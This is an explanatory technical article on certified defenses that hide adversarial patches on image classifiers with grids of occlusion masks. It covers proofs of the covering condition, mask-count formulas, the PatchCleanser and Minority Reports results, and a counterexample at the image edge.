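# How a grid of occlusion masks is guaranteed to cover an adversarial patch

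## Adversarial patches and the idea of hiding them with masks

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker fills with chosen pixels to make an image classifier give the wrong label. An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "stop sign". One family of defenses slides an opaque block, the mask, over the image, classifies every partly covered copy and compares the labels. If the mask is large enough for the distance between its positions, it hides the whole patch in at least one of them, wherever the attacker put the patch.

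Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) proposed the attack in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16, a standard image network, returned "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, it returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. Most earlier attacks had changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice, but this one made a visible change in a single spot. The same sticker worked in many scenes, so the attacker didn't need to know the picture in advance. The usual worry is about road signs. *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Xiang and Mittal, 2022) shows a stop sign that a classifier labels as an 80 speed limit once a patch is added. Patches are still a problem, and in *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used single patches to disrupt several robot-control models in simulation.

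### What the attacker may do

A guarantee needs an exact statement of what the attacker can do, which security researchers call a threat model. In the threat model of *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), the attacker picks one region anywhere in the image and sets its pixels to any values. The attacker also knows the whole defense, including the network's parameters and the position of every mask. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same threat model, with a square region.

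Here x is the clean image, x′ is the attacked image, and P is the set of pixels under the patch. The attacked image x′ matches x outside P and can take any pixel values inside it. The proofs use nothing else about the attacker, so they hold however the patch was made.

The defender has to assume a patch bound, which is the largest patch size and shape that the defense must handle. This is usually a square with sides of p pixels. Xiang and colleagues mostly test squares that cover 1 to 3% of the image. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 2% patch is about 32 pixels on a side. The guarantee doesn't hold if the real patch exceeds the bound.

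Assuming the attacker has full knowledge is reasonable because defenses that assume less have a poor record. McCoyd and colleagues describe an earlier defense that, unlike masking, searched the image for a suspicious region and painted over it. The search relied on a rule of thumb, so any attack that fooled the rule would get past the defense, and other researchers later broke it.

### Why a hidden patch has no effect

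Suppose a mask overwrites every pixel in some square block M with a fixed shade of grey, and suppose that M contains the whole of P. Apply the mask to the clean image and to the attacked one, and compare the results pixel by pixel. A pixel inside M is grey in both. A pixel outside M is also outside P, so the attacker did not change it, and again the two images agree. They are therefore the same image. With M(x) for the masked copy of x and f for the classifier:

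M(x′) = M(x), and so f(M(x′)) = f(M(x)).

The attacker has no influence on that prediction. McCoyd and colleagues call this the core observation of their security analysis. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which extends masking defenses to robot control, states in a lemma on "attack erasure" that the masked images are equal, provided that the masks overwrite what they cover with fixed values.

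That condition matters because a mask that only blurred the block would let the attacker's pixels affect the result, and the equation would fail. Extending the surrounding picture into the block would be safe as long as the filling procedure uses only pixels outside M, since those are the same in both images. The classifier must also be deterministic, always giving the same label for the same input.

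The equation does not guarantee that the label is correct. If the mask hides the banana along with the sticker, the classifier may well predict "notebook", an error the patch did not cause. The argument also requires the mask to cover the whole patch. If even one pixel of the patch is left uncovered, the two masked images can differ, and McCoyd and colleagues assume that the attacker might then control the prediction entirely. A mostly covered patch will often fail to fool the classifier, but a proof cannot rely on that.

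### Trying many positions

If the defender knew where the patch was, one mask would be enough to cover it. Since the defender does not know, the defense tries a list of mask positions. The list is the same for every image, so the attacker cannot change where the masks go. It could contain every possible position, but each one requires a run of the classifier, and Xiang and colleagues count about 40,000 positions for a 24-pixel mask on a 224-pixel image (201 along each side, and 201 × 201 = 40,401). Practical defenses therefore move the mask several pixels at a time.

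The image has side n, the largest allowed patch has side p and the mask has side m, all in pixels. The stride s is the step from one mask to the next, and k is the number of mask positions along one side of the image.

A one-dimensional strip of n = 6 pixels, numbered 0 to 5, is enough to show how the patch and masks interact. A patch that covers p = 2 neighboring pixels can be in five positions. For each position, the table lists the masks that hide the patch completely. The first two mask layouts are from an example by Xiang and colleagues, and the third is deliberately bad, for comparison.

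| Patch on pixels | m = 2, s = 1 (k = 5) | m = 3, s = 2 (k = 3) | m = 2, s = 2 (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | mask 0–1 | mask 0–2 | mask 0–1 |
| 1–2 | mask 1–2 | mask 0–2 | none |
| 2–3 | mask 2–3 | mask 2–4 | mask 2–3 |
| 3–4 | mask 3–4 | masks 2–4 and 3–5 | none |
| 4–5 | mask 4–5 | mask 3–5 | mask 4–5 |

In the middle layout, the last mask starts at pixel 3 because a mask starting at pixel 4 would run off the end of the strip. The third layout uses the same number of masks and covers every pixel of the strip, but it fails because a patch on pixels 1–2 straddles two masks and neither hides all of it. A covering mask set has, for each allowed patch position, at least one mask that hides the whole patch. Xiang and colleagues call this property "R-covering", where R is the set of regions the attacker may choose from.

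On a square image the same positions apply along both axes, so there are k² masks, 25 for the first layout and 9 for the second. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic example. It defends pictures of road signs with n = 32 against patches with p = 5, using m = 9, s = 5 and k = 6, which gives 36 masks. A longer stride would require fewer classifier runs but larger masks, which hide more of the sign.

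### What a certificate proves

Classifying an image under each mask in turn gives a list of one-mask predictions. If the image contains a patch, the attacker may control many of these predictions, but a covering mask set guarantees at least one that the attacker cannot affect. The defender does not know which one, so the defense needs a further rule to turn the list into a final answer. A certificate is a proof that, for a given image and patch bound, no allowed patch can make that answer fail in the way the defense is meant to rule out.

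A detection certificate proves that no allowed patch can cause a wrong label without raising an alert. A recovery certificate proves that the defense returns the true label for every allowed patch, with no alert or abstention.

A tester can check one-mask and two-mask correctness without running an attack, by applying the masks to a clean image whose true label is known and looking at the classifier's labels. One-mask correctness means the classifier gives the true label under each mask on its own. Two-mask correctness means it does so under every pair of masks. PatchCleanser relies on this second condition because it masks images a second time to settle disagreements. A mask that hides the patch makes the attacked image identical to the clean image under the same mask, so tests on clean images show what the classifier will predict when the patch is hidden.

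Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images for which the stated certificate holds. With a vision transformer (a common type of image network) as the classifier, Xiang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 62.1% for recovery on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. No patch within that bound changes the answer for those images. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, because an attacker could make the classifier fail on some of the remaining 37.9%, but others may be safe even though the defense doesn't certify them. McCoyd and colleagues suspect that many of the images their own defense leaves uncertified are safe.

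That figure describes test images, though, and is no guarantee for a particular picture from a camera, whose true label nobody has supplied. A defense could use the classifier's own label for the unmasked picture instead, and issue a certificate when every masked copy agrees with it. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a clean image passes this check and a patch then changes its unmasked label, the attacked picture fails. The mask that hides the patch brings back the clean label, which disagrees with the new unmasked one. The defense may still return the right label, but it cannot certify the picture, even though this is where a certificate would be most useful. *MRCert* avoids this problem with checks that put up to four masks on the same picture.

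### Geometry and classifier

All of these defenses require two conditions. The first is that the mask set covers every allowed patch position. This depends only on n, p, m and s, so one proof holds for every image and every network. The second is that the classifier gives the true label on masked copies of the clean image. This does not follow from the geometry of the masks, so it must be checked for each image. PatchCleanser's certification procedure checks the two conditions separately. It first rejects the mask set if it does not cover every allowed position. Otherwise, it runs the classifier on the masked copies and stops at the first wrong label.

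To examine the second fact while holding the first fixed, Saxena and colleagues kept the masks, the defense and the certification procedure the same and changed only how they trained the classifier. With ordinary training of a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer network), recovery was certified for 4.8% of 2,000 test images. The same architecture reached 60.0% after training on signs with pairs of the defense's masks over them.

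The reason is that a road sign's meaning sits in a small symbol at its center. Once a mask hides the digits, speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 are indistinguishable. In a smaller network with ordinary training, a mask at the border produced an error rate of about 3%, while the four masks over the center raised it to between 50 and 59%. Thirty-six masks make 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself, and an image loses its certificate if even one pair produces a wrong label. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate. Against actual patches, the ordinary ResNet-50 did slightly worse with the defense (74.6% correct) than without it (76.6%), although the masks covered every patch. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once, so the exact figures could change somewhat, but a gap of 55 points is unlikely to be due to chance. McCoyd and colleagues had also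 found earlier that their defense was "extremely ineffective" without training on occluded images.

A perfect classifier also can't make up for a layout in which no single mask covers the whole patch. Suppose the classifier labels every masked copy of the clean strip correctly, but the defender uses the third layout in the table. If the attacker puts the patch on pixels 1–2, every masked copy contains at least one of the attacker's pixels. The no-influence argument then applies to none of the copies, so correct labels on the clean strip don't guarantee correct labels on the attacked one.

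### Where the idea came from

McCoyd and colleagues introduced the Minority Reports defense in April 2020 to detect patch attacks. To protect 28-pixel images of handwritten digits against 5-pixel patches, they moved a 7-pixel mask one pixel at a time, which gives a 22 × 22 grid of predictions. Wherever the patch lies, there is a 3 × 3 block of mask positions that each hide it completely. The simplest version of the defense raises an alarm when all the predictions in one such block agree on a label and all those in another agree on a different label. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can then force the system to raise alerts forever, which is a problem for a car with no human driver to take over.

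PatchCleanser recovers the correct label of an image that contains a patch. Xiang and colleagues released it in August 2021 and published it at the USENIX Security Symposium a year later. Part of its appeal was that it treats the classifier as a black box. The leading certified defenses of the time restricted each internal feature of the network to a small part of the image. This limited the damage a patch could do, but it also held accuracy on clean ImageNet images to around 55%, when undefended networks reached 80 to 90%. PatchCleanser reached 83.9% on clean images when set up to defend against a patch covering 2% of the image.

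Both defenses treated the arrangement of the masks as a means to an end, but Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) made it the main subject of *CertMask*, calling the problem "Adversarial Patch Covering". They look for the smallest number of identical rectangular masks that guarantees at least t of them fully cover a patch whose location is unknown (they write k for t). Lyu and colleagues published the work in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

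## Proof that a strided grid of masks covers every patch

A mask set is covering if, for every region P the attacker may choose, it contains a mask M with P ⊆ M. Xiang and colleagues write patches and masks as arrays with 0 for pixels inside the block and 1 elsewhere. They require the mask's entry to be no larger than the patch's entry at every pixel, so the mask must be 0 wherever the patch is 0. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reuses this definition for a later, faster defense and calls the covering mask set the most important parameter of the masking procedure.

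The definition doesn't specify the shape, number or arrangement of the masks. PatchCleanser uses equal squares on a grid, and whether these cover every patch depends on a single inequality between mask size, patch size and stride. The horizontal and vertical directions can be treated separately, so the proof can start with a one-dimensional strip.

### One mask on a strip

Number the pixels of the strip from 0 to n − 1. A patch of length p that starts at pixel x occupies pixels x to x + p − 1. It has to fit on the strip, so x can be anything from 0 to n − p, which makes n − p + 1 possible positions. A mask of length m that starts at pixel a occupies pixels a to a + m − 1. The mask hides the patch exactly when it starts no later than the patch and ends no earlier:

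a ≤ x and x + p ≤ a + m.

Both conditions are limits on x, and together they give

a ≤ x ≤ a + m − p.

The mask therefore hides exactly the patches that start at one of the m − p + 1 consecutive pixels from a to a + m − p. For example, a 64-pixel mask hides a 32-pixel patch in 33 positions. This simplifies the problem, because each patch can be treated as a single point (its starting pixel) and each mask as a run of m − p + 1 points.

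Lyu and colleagues make the same reduction using the patch's center. In their Theorem 1, a mask from x to x + M fully covers a patch with center C and radius r if and only if x + r ≤ C ≤ x + M − r. They call this range of centers the effective coverage interval. Its length is M − 2r, or m − p in the notation used here, which is one less than the count above. The two differ because Lyu and colleagues measure length on a continuous line, where the distance from 0 to 32 is 32, while the count above is of whole numbers, and there are 33 of those from 0 to 32. On a continuous line, a patch 32 pixels wide could also start partway through a pixel and touch 33 pixels, and the shorter interval allows for this. A patch made of whole pixels needs no such allowance, so m − p + 1 is the right number for it.

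It is enough to prove the result for patches of length exactly p, because any shorter patch lies inside a patch of length p that fits on the strip, and a mask that hides the longer patch also hides the shorter one.

### How far apart the masks can be

Suppose one mask starts at a and the next at a + s. The left mask hides patches that start anywhere up to a + m − p, and the right mask takes over at a + s. No starting pixel falls between them exactly when a + s ≤ a + m − p + 1, which gives the covering condition:

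s ≤ m − p + 1, or equivalently m ≥ p + s − 1.

The second form follows from the hardest patch for the left mask to cover, which starts at a + s − 1, one pixel before the right mask. The right mask misses the patch's first pixel, so the left mask has to cover the whole patch. It needs s − 1 pixels to reach the patch and p more to cover it.

If the stride s is greater than m − p + 1, neither the mask at a nor the mask at a + s covers the patches that start from a + m − p + 1 to a + s − 1. Masks farther left end sooner and masks farther right start later, so they don't cover these patches either. The two masks therefore miss s − (m − p + 1) starting positions between them. Masks laid edge to edge (s = m) miss p − 1 positions at every joint, so they guarantee coverage only for a patch of one pixel.

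### The last mask, and the full proof

PatchCleanser places masks at 0, s, 2s and so on, for as long as a whole mask still fits. The last one starts at ⌊(n − m)/s⌋ · s, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If s doesn't divide n − m exactly, this mask stops short of the end of the strip, so PatchCleanser adds one more at n − m, flush with the end. The distance between these two masks is the remainder when n − m is divided by s, which is less than s, so the last step can't leave a gap.

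Now take any patch, starting at x, and look at the last mask that starts at or before x. Call its start a. There always is one, because the first mask starts at 0. There are two cases:

- If this is the final mask of the strip, then a = n − m. The patch fits on the strip, so x ≤ n − p, and n − p is the same as a + m − p.
- Otherwise the next mask starts after x and at most s pixels after a. So x ≤ a + s − 1, and the covering condition makes this at most a + m − p.

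In both cases a ≤ x ≤ a + m − p, so the mask at a hides the patch. The set therefore covers every patch of length p or less whenever m ≥ p + s − 1 and the mask fits (m ≤ n).

The proof fails without the extra mask at the end. With n = 224, p = 32, m = 64 and s = 33, the regular masks start at 0, 33, 66, 99 and 132. The last of these ends at pixel 195, so it can't fully cover a patch that starts after 164. This leaves 28 starting positions uncovered, from 165 to 192, and an attacker who knows the layout would put the patch at the right-hand edge. The extra mask starts at 160 and covers a patch at any of these positions.

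### PatchCleanser's own proof

Xiang and colleagues state the result as Lemma 4, but solve for the patch size instead of the mask size. A grid with mask size m and stride s covers every patch no larger than m − s + 1. Someone who already has a grid can use this form to find which patch sizes it protects against.

Their proof uses the first two masks, which occupy pixels 0 to m − 1 and s to s + m − 1, and a patch of the largest permitted length, p = m − s + 1. If the first mask does not completely cover the patch, the patch must start at pixel (m − 1) − (p − 1) + 1 or later. That simplifies to m − p + 1, which equals s. The second mask starts at s, so they conclude that it covers any patch that the first does not.

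The proof's idea is right, but it skips steps. A patch that starts at s or later may still extend past the end of the second mask. On the 224-pixel strip, a patch on pixels 70 to 101 lies outside the first mask and extends past the second, which ends at pixel 96. The third mask, on pixels 66 to 129, covers it. The argument therefore has to be repeated from one mask to the next, which the proof shortens to "without loss of generality". The repetition needs the mask at n − m in order to end, but the proof of the lemma doesn't mention that mask. Choosing the last mask that starts at or before the patch avoids the repetition and makes the role of the final mask explicit.

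Xiang and colleagues then say that the mask "needs to be" at least p + s − 1 pixels long, but their lemma shows only that this length is enough. A shorter mask fails if two masks in the set are actually s pixels apart, because it misses some patch positions between them. On a very short strip, the masks may be closer together. With n = 6, p = 2 and s = 5, the formula gives a 6-pixel mask. But 4-pixel masks would start at 0 and n − m = 2, only 2 pixels apart instead of 5, and would cover all five patch positions. This exception makes no difference in practice, since the defender could state the stride as 2.

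### Counting the masks

The regular starts number ⌊(n − m)/s⌋ + 1, and the mask at n − m adds one more if it isn't already among them. Both cases fit into one formula, with ⌈ ⌉ for rounding up:

k = ⌈(n − m)/s⌉ + 1.

When the mask has the shortest length that the covering condition allows, m = p + s − 1, the formula becomes simpler. Then n − m = (n − p + 1) − s. Dividing by s gives (n − p + 1)/s − 1, and the −1 cancels the +1:

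k = ⌈(n − p + 1)/s⌉.

The strip has n − p + 1 patch positions and each mask hides s of them, so the number of masks is ⌈(n − p + 1)/s⌉. Whether another arrangement could use fewer masks is a separate question, especially in two dimensions.

PatchCleanser's toy case, a six-pixel strip with a two-pixel patch, has five patch positions. The formula gives ⌈5/1⌉ = 5 masks for s = 1 and ⌈5/2⌉ = 3 for s = 2, which matches the earlier table. With s = 2, the regular starts are 0 and 2, and the third mask starts at 3 because n − m = 3 is not a multiple of 2. Each mask hides two patch positions, so three masks have room for six. There are only five, so two masks hide position 3.

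### Two dimensions

A square patch in an image has a horizontal start x and a vertical start y, and a square mask has starts a and b. The mask hides the patch exactly when it does so along both axes:

a ≤ x ≤ a + m − p and b ≤ y ≤ b + m − p.

The first condition involves only x and a, and the second involves only y and b. The mask set has one mask at every combination of a horizontal and a vertical start from the one-dimensional construction. For a patch at (x, y), the one-dimensional proof gives a start a that works for x and a start b that works for y. The mask at (a, b) is in the set and hides the patch. This construction uses k² masks on a square image.

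The proof relies on the mask set containing every combination of row and column starts. In the toy case, masks placed only along the diagonal, at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 3), would use all three starts on each axis but would not cover a patch in the top right corner.

Xiang and colleagues apply the formulas to each axis separately, with its own image length, patch length and number of masks, so the formulas also work for rectangular images and patches. The Princeton INSPIRE Research Group (2021), which published the code for PatchCleanser, gives a sample command for a patch of 16 by 64 pixels on a 224-pixel image with a stride of 32. The masks then measure 47 by 95 pixels, and there are 7 positions along the first axis and 6 along the second, or 42 masks in all. Along the second axis the masks start at 0, 32, 64, 96, 128 and 129. The sixth starts only one pixel after the fifth and is needed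 only for the last patch position, at the very edge of the image. A stride of 33 on that axis would lengthen the mask by one pixel, to 96, but would cover every patch position with five masks instead of six, reducing the total to 35.

### From a budget to a grid

Choosing the stride by hand can waste masks like this, so PatchCleanser normally works in the other direction. The defender decides how many masks per side the computer can afford, and the formulas give the stride and the mask size:

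s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1.

The stride in this formula is the shortest that stays within the budget. A grid with stride s needs ⌈(n − p + 1)/s⌉ masks per side, which is no more than k exactly when s ≥ (n − p + 1)/k. A shorter stride means a smaller mask, so the formula also gives the smallest mask that this construction allows for the budget. With k = 1, a single mask covers the whole image, which hides the patch but leaves nothing to classify.

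The resulting grid can use fewer masks than the budget permits. In the toy case, a budget of four masks per side gives s = ⌈5/4⌉ = 2, and a grid with that stride has three per side. On a 224-pixel image with a 32-pixel patch, a budget of 16 per side gives s = 13 and 15 masks per side.

The Princeton INSPIRE Research Group's code follows these steps closely. The user can set either the stride or the number of masks per side, but not both. The program adds the mask at n − m only if the division leaves a remainder, so it never tests the same mask twice. It also limits the mask size to the image size, which matters only when the user sets the stride, because the budget formula never gives a mask longer than n.

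PatchCleanser's standard setting is six masks per side. For an image with n = 224 and a patch with p = 32, there are 193 patch positions along each axis. The stride is s = ⌈193/6⌉ = 33, and the mask width is m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each axis, which gives 36 masks. Each mask hides 33 positions per axis. Six times 33 is 198, five more than 193, because the last two masks both hide positions 160 to 164.

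Thirty-six masks thus cover all 193 × 193 = 37,249 patch positions in the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels and has the same default of 6 × 6 masks. Because every patch position lies inside at least one mask, it keeps one record per mask instead of one per position to find where in the image a patch could do damage.

The next table applies the formulas to other budgets, with the same image and patch. The pairs column gives the number of two-mask predictions needed to certify one image, including each mask paired with itself. Xiang and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with the number of masks for such grids.

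| Masks per side, k | Stride, s | Mask side, m | Masks, k² | Pairs of masks | Share of the image under one mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 128 | 4 | 10 | 32.7% |
| 3 | 65 | 96 | 9 | 45 | 18.4% |
| 4 | 49 | 80 | 16 | 136 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 39 | 70 | 25 | 325 | 9.8% |
| 6 | 33 | 64 | 36 | 666 | 8.2% |
| 8 | 25 | 56 | 64 | 2,080 | 6.3% |
| 12 | 17 | 48 | 144 | 10,440 | 4.6% |
| 193 | 1 | 32 | 37,249 | 693,762,625 | 2.0% |

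All of these grids cover every patch position, but they differ in how many masks they use and how much of the image those masks hide. With two masks per side, one mask hides a third of the image, and two masks in opposite corners hide 63%. Using three masks per side adds only five masks and reduces the share hidden by one mask to less than a fifth. Further reductions shrink quickly. Going from 8 to 12 masks per side adds 80 masks and lowers that share by less than two percentage points.

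This is because m = 31 + ⌈193/k⌉ here, so adding masks reduces only the second term, and the mask can never be smaller than the patch. The last row of the table shows that limit, where the stride is one pixel and the masks are exactly as large as the patch. On the graphics card that Xiang and colleagues used, an undefended vision transformer took 16.7 milliseconds per image. At that speed, one round of 37,249 masked copies would take more than ten minutes, compared with 0.6 seconds for 36 copies. Processing copies in batches would shorten both times, but the stride-one grid would still need about a thousand times as many predictions.

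The budget can also stay fixed while the patch bound changes. With six masks per side, PatchCleanser's test patches of 23, 32 and 39 pixels (about 1, 2 and 3% of the image) need masks of 56, 64 and 69 pixels. From the smallest patch to the largest, the patch grows by 16 pixels but the mask grows by only 13, because a larger patch has fewer possible positions, which shortens the stride. The 39-pixel patch has 186 positions, which divide evenly into six strides of 31. Each mask therefore hides the patch at 31 positions that no other mask covers, and the regular grid already ends flush with the edge of the image.

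### A mask that is one pixel too small

The "−1" in m = p + s − 1 is easy to get wrong. Suppose a defender keeps the stride of 33 but makes the masks 63 pixels wide instead of 64. Each mask then hides 32 patch positions per axis instead of 33, and the final mask moves to n − m = 161.

| Mask starts at | Patch starts it hides, m = 64 | Patch starts it hides, m = 63 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–32 | 0–31 |
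| 33 | 33–65 | 33–64 |
| 66 | 66–98 | 66–97 |
| 99 | 99–131 | 99–130 |
| 132 | 132–164 | 132–163 |
| 160 (161 if m = 63) | 160–192 | 161–192 |

No single mask now fully covers a patch that starts at 32, 65, 98 or 131. For example, a patch that starts at 32 occupies pixels 32 to 63. The first mask ends at pixel 62, so it misses the patch's last pixel, and the second starts at pixel 33, so it misses the first. The last two masks start only 29 pixels apart, so there is no fifth gap.

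No mask fully covers a patch whose horizontal or vertical start is one of these four values. The other 189 starts on each axis are safe, so 193² − 189² = 1,528 of the 37,249 positions are unsafe, or 4.1%. The attacker knows the grid and can choose an unsafe position every time, so 4.1% is not the chance of a successful attack. At most of these positions, the best mask leaves a line of 32 of the patch's 1,024 pixels uncovered, which is enough to void the proof.

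The error is hard to notice by looking at the masks, since they still overlap by 30 pixels and every pixel of the image lies under at least one of them. The right thing to test is patch positions, and a few lines of Python are enough for one axis:

```
starts = set(range(0, n - m + 1, s)) | {n - m}
missed = [x for x in range(n - p + 1)
          if not any(a <= x and x + p <= a + m for a in starts)]
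```

With n = 224, p = 32, m = 64 and s = 33, the masks miss no patch positions. With m = 63, they miss positions 32, 65, 98 and 131.

The certification procedure that Xiang and colleagues describe includes such a test, but the Princeton INSPIRE Research Group's certification script does not. The script builds its masks from the formula, which guarantees coverage, and then checks only whether the classifier's labels are right. This is sound as long as the formula is right. But if someone adapting the code wrote p + s − 2 for the mask size, the script would still print a certified accuracy without warning. That accuracy might be slightly higher, because smaller masks hide less of each object.

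A defender who uses 63-pixel masks has to shorten the stride to 32. The 193 patch positions then need ⌈193/32⌉ = 7 masks per side, because six masks cover at most 192. The whole image takes 49 masks instead of 36, and the seventh mask on each axis is needed only for the patch position that starts at pixel 192.

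## Covering a patch several times, and the counterexample at the image edge

A mask of p + s − 1 pixels is just long enough for the grid to hide each patch once. Minority Reports, the detection defense of McCoyd and colleagues, uses longer masks so that several of them hide the same patch. For a 5-pixel patch and a stride of one pixel, a 5-pixel mask would be enough to hide each patch once, but Minority Reports uses a 7-pixel mask. The two extra pixels give three covering masks along each axis, or nine in total. The name refers to the predictions on these nine masked images, a minority that the attacker can't influence.

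### How the vote works

On a 28 × 28 image, the defense classifies 22 × 22 = 484 masked copies and stores the results in a prediction grid, where cell (a, b) holds the prediction for the mask that starts at (a, b). The network also receives a map of the masked pixels. The attacker can't change that map, so they still can't influence a prediction made with the patch hidden.

The defense then gives one vote to each 3 × 3 block of neighboring cells, for a total of 20 × 20 = 400 blocks. In the simple version, a block votes for a label if all nine of its predictions agree on it, and otherwise abstains. If all the votes go to one label, the defense returns that label. If two or more labels receive votes, it raises an alert and does not classify the image.

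Suppose the patch starts at (10, 10). The masks that hide it start at 8, 9 or 10 on each axis, and their nine predictions fill one block. If the classifier labels all nine masked images correctly, the block votes for the true label, whatever the patch contains. If a wrong label wins another block, the defense raises an alert. Otherwise, it returns the true label.

McCoyd and colleagues issue a detection certificate for a clean image when every block votes for the true label, with no abstentions. They reason that at least one of those votes must survive any patch.

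### Why nine masks

Each block uses nine masks to prevent false alarms. In McCoyd and colleagues' experiments, most clean images produced a grid of nearly identical predictions with a few scattered errors. If each prediction had its own vote, any of those errors would set off an alert. A block votes for a wrong label only if the classifier makes the same mistake under all nine masks.

That protects less than it seems to, because any two of the nine masks share at least 25 of their 49 pixels. When one mask hides an important stroke of a digit, its neighbors often hide it too. McCoyd and colleagues show a clean image whose predictions are mostly "3" with a cluster of "5", and the simple version treats it as an attack.

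Requiring all nine predictions to agree also reduces the number of certificates. One wrong prediction can make as many as nine blocks abstain, and a single abstention prevents certification. The full version of the defense therefore uses a looser rule. For each label, it takes the classifier's nine confidence scores in the block, drops the lowest and averages the other eight. The block votes for the label if the average reaches a threshold τ.

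Huang, Ma and Li (2021) point out in *PatchCensor*, a later detection defense, that tolerating outliers lets some attacks through undetected. This shouldn't matter for a certified image as long as nine masks each hide the patch, because all nine sets of scores, and therefore the block's vote, are the same as on the clean image.

The threshold controls a trade-off between clean accuracy and certified accuracy. Clean accuracy here is the share of unattacked images that get the right label without an alert. McCoyd and colleagues reported results for 5 × 5 patches at three settings for each of three datasets: CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), Fashion MNIST (clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

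| Dataset | Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy (detection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | low τ | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | middle τ | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | high τ | 92.4% | 43.8% |
| Fashion MNIST | low τ | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | middle τ | 93.0% | 69.4% |
| Fashion MNIST | high τ | 93.9% | 42.0% |
| MNIST | low τ | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| MNIST | middle τ | 99.0% | 75.8% |
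| MNIST | high τ | 99.4% | 64.2% |

With a low threshold, blocks vote easily and few abstain. Almost every image that raises no false alarm is therefore certified, but there are many false alarms. With a high threshold, stray errors rarely win a vote, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is within 0.1 points of the network's own 92.5%. However, more blocks abstain, and the defense loses nearly half of its certificates. *Background and Occlusion Defenses Against Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Patches*, a Berkeley dissertation that covers the same defense, reports a false-alarm rate of 0.2% at this setting.

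McCoyd and colleagues compare their method with an earlier certified defense that reached only 47.8% clean and 30.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, the earlier defense certified recovery, which is harder than detection.

### The mask size for t covering masks

For a 224-pixel image with a 32-pixel patch and a stride of one, Minority Reports would need a 34-pixel mask and 191 × 191 = 36,481 predictions. Extending the single-cover argument gives the mask size for longer strides.

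By the single-cover condition, the masks that hide a patch starting at x are those whose start a lies in the range

x − (m − p) ≤ a ≤ x.

This range contains m − p + 1 consecutive pixels, and away from the edges there is a mask start every s pixels. Any run of ts consecutive pixels contains exactly t mask starts. A run one pixel shorter contains only t − 1 if it begins just after a mask start. So every patch away from the edges has at least t covering masks along each axis exactly when m − p + 1 ≥ ts, or

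m ≥ p + ts − 1.

With t = 1, this is the covering condition for a single mask. With t = 3 and s = 1, it gives a mask width of p + 2, which is the 7-pixel mask Minority Reports uses for a 5-pixel patch. Since the two axes are independent, t mask positions that cover the patch along each axis give t² masks that cover it in the image.

For strides longer than one pixel, McCoyd and colleagues give a slightly different rule, p + 3s. They start from p + 2s, which provides nine covering masks when the patch lines up with the mask starts, and add one more stride for patches that don't line up. But a patch can start at most s − 1 pixels after a mask does, so p + 3s − 1 is enough. In their example, p = 10 and s = 2, so their rule gives a 16-pixel mask where 15 pixels would do:

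| Mask side | Covering masks per axis, patch starts on an even pixel | Patch starts on an odd pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 4 | 3 |

The extra pixel does no harm to the guarantee and hides only a little more of the image.

### A patch in the corner

McCoyd and colleagues claim that a full 3 × 3 block of unaffected predictions exists wherever the patch is. The Princeton INSPIRE Research Group found that this is false at the edge of the image, and recorded the problem in notes_on_mr.md in the original PatchCleanser code repository (inspire-group/PatchCleanser on GitHub).

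The counterexample is a patch in the top left corner, which includes pixel (0, 0). Only the mask that starts at this pixel covers it, because no mask starts farther up or to the left. Only one prediction is therefore free of the attacker's influence, but the proof requires nine. Larger masks don't help if every mask starts inside the image, because only a mask that starts at column 0 can cover a patch that touches the left edge.

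For a 28-pixel image, the count along one axis is as follows:

| Patch starts at x | Masks that hide it start at | Number of masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 21 | x − 2, x − 1, x | 3 |
| 22 | 20, 21 | 2 |
| 23 | 21 | 1 |

Only 20 of the 24 patch positions per axis have three covering masks. In the whole image, 20 × 20 = 400 of the 576 positions have the promised block, and the other 176 (31%) don't. The voting grid is too small to have a block for every position, since each block contains exactly the masks that hide one patch position and there are only 400 blocks.

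The Princeton INSPIRE Research Group's notes use 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images as their example and give the prediction grid as 25 × 25. It should be 26 × 26, since 32 − 7 + 1 = 26, but the error doesn't affect the argument. For this image size, the same count gives 208 of 784 patch positions without a full block.

### How a wrong label gets through

Suppose all 484 predictions for a clean image of a handwritten 5 are "5". All 400 blocks then vote for "5", so the image gets a certificate. The attacker now puts a patch in the top left corner. The prediction under the mask at (0, 0) has to stay "5", but the proof assumes that the attacker may control the other 483 and so could change them all to "3".

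The top left block now contains one "5" and eight "3"s, so it abstains. The other 399 blocks vote for "3". With only one label among the votes, the defense returns "3" without an alert, an outcome the certificate had ruled out.

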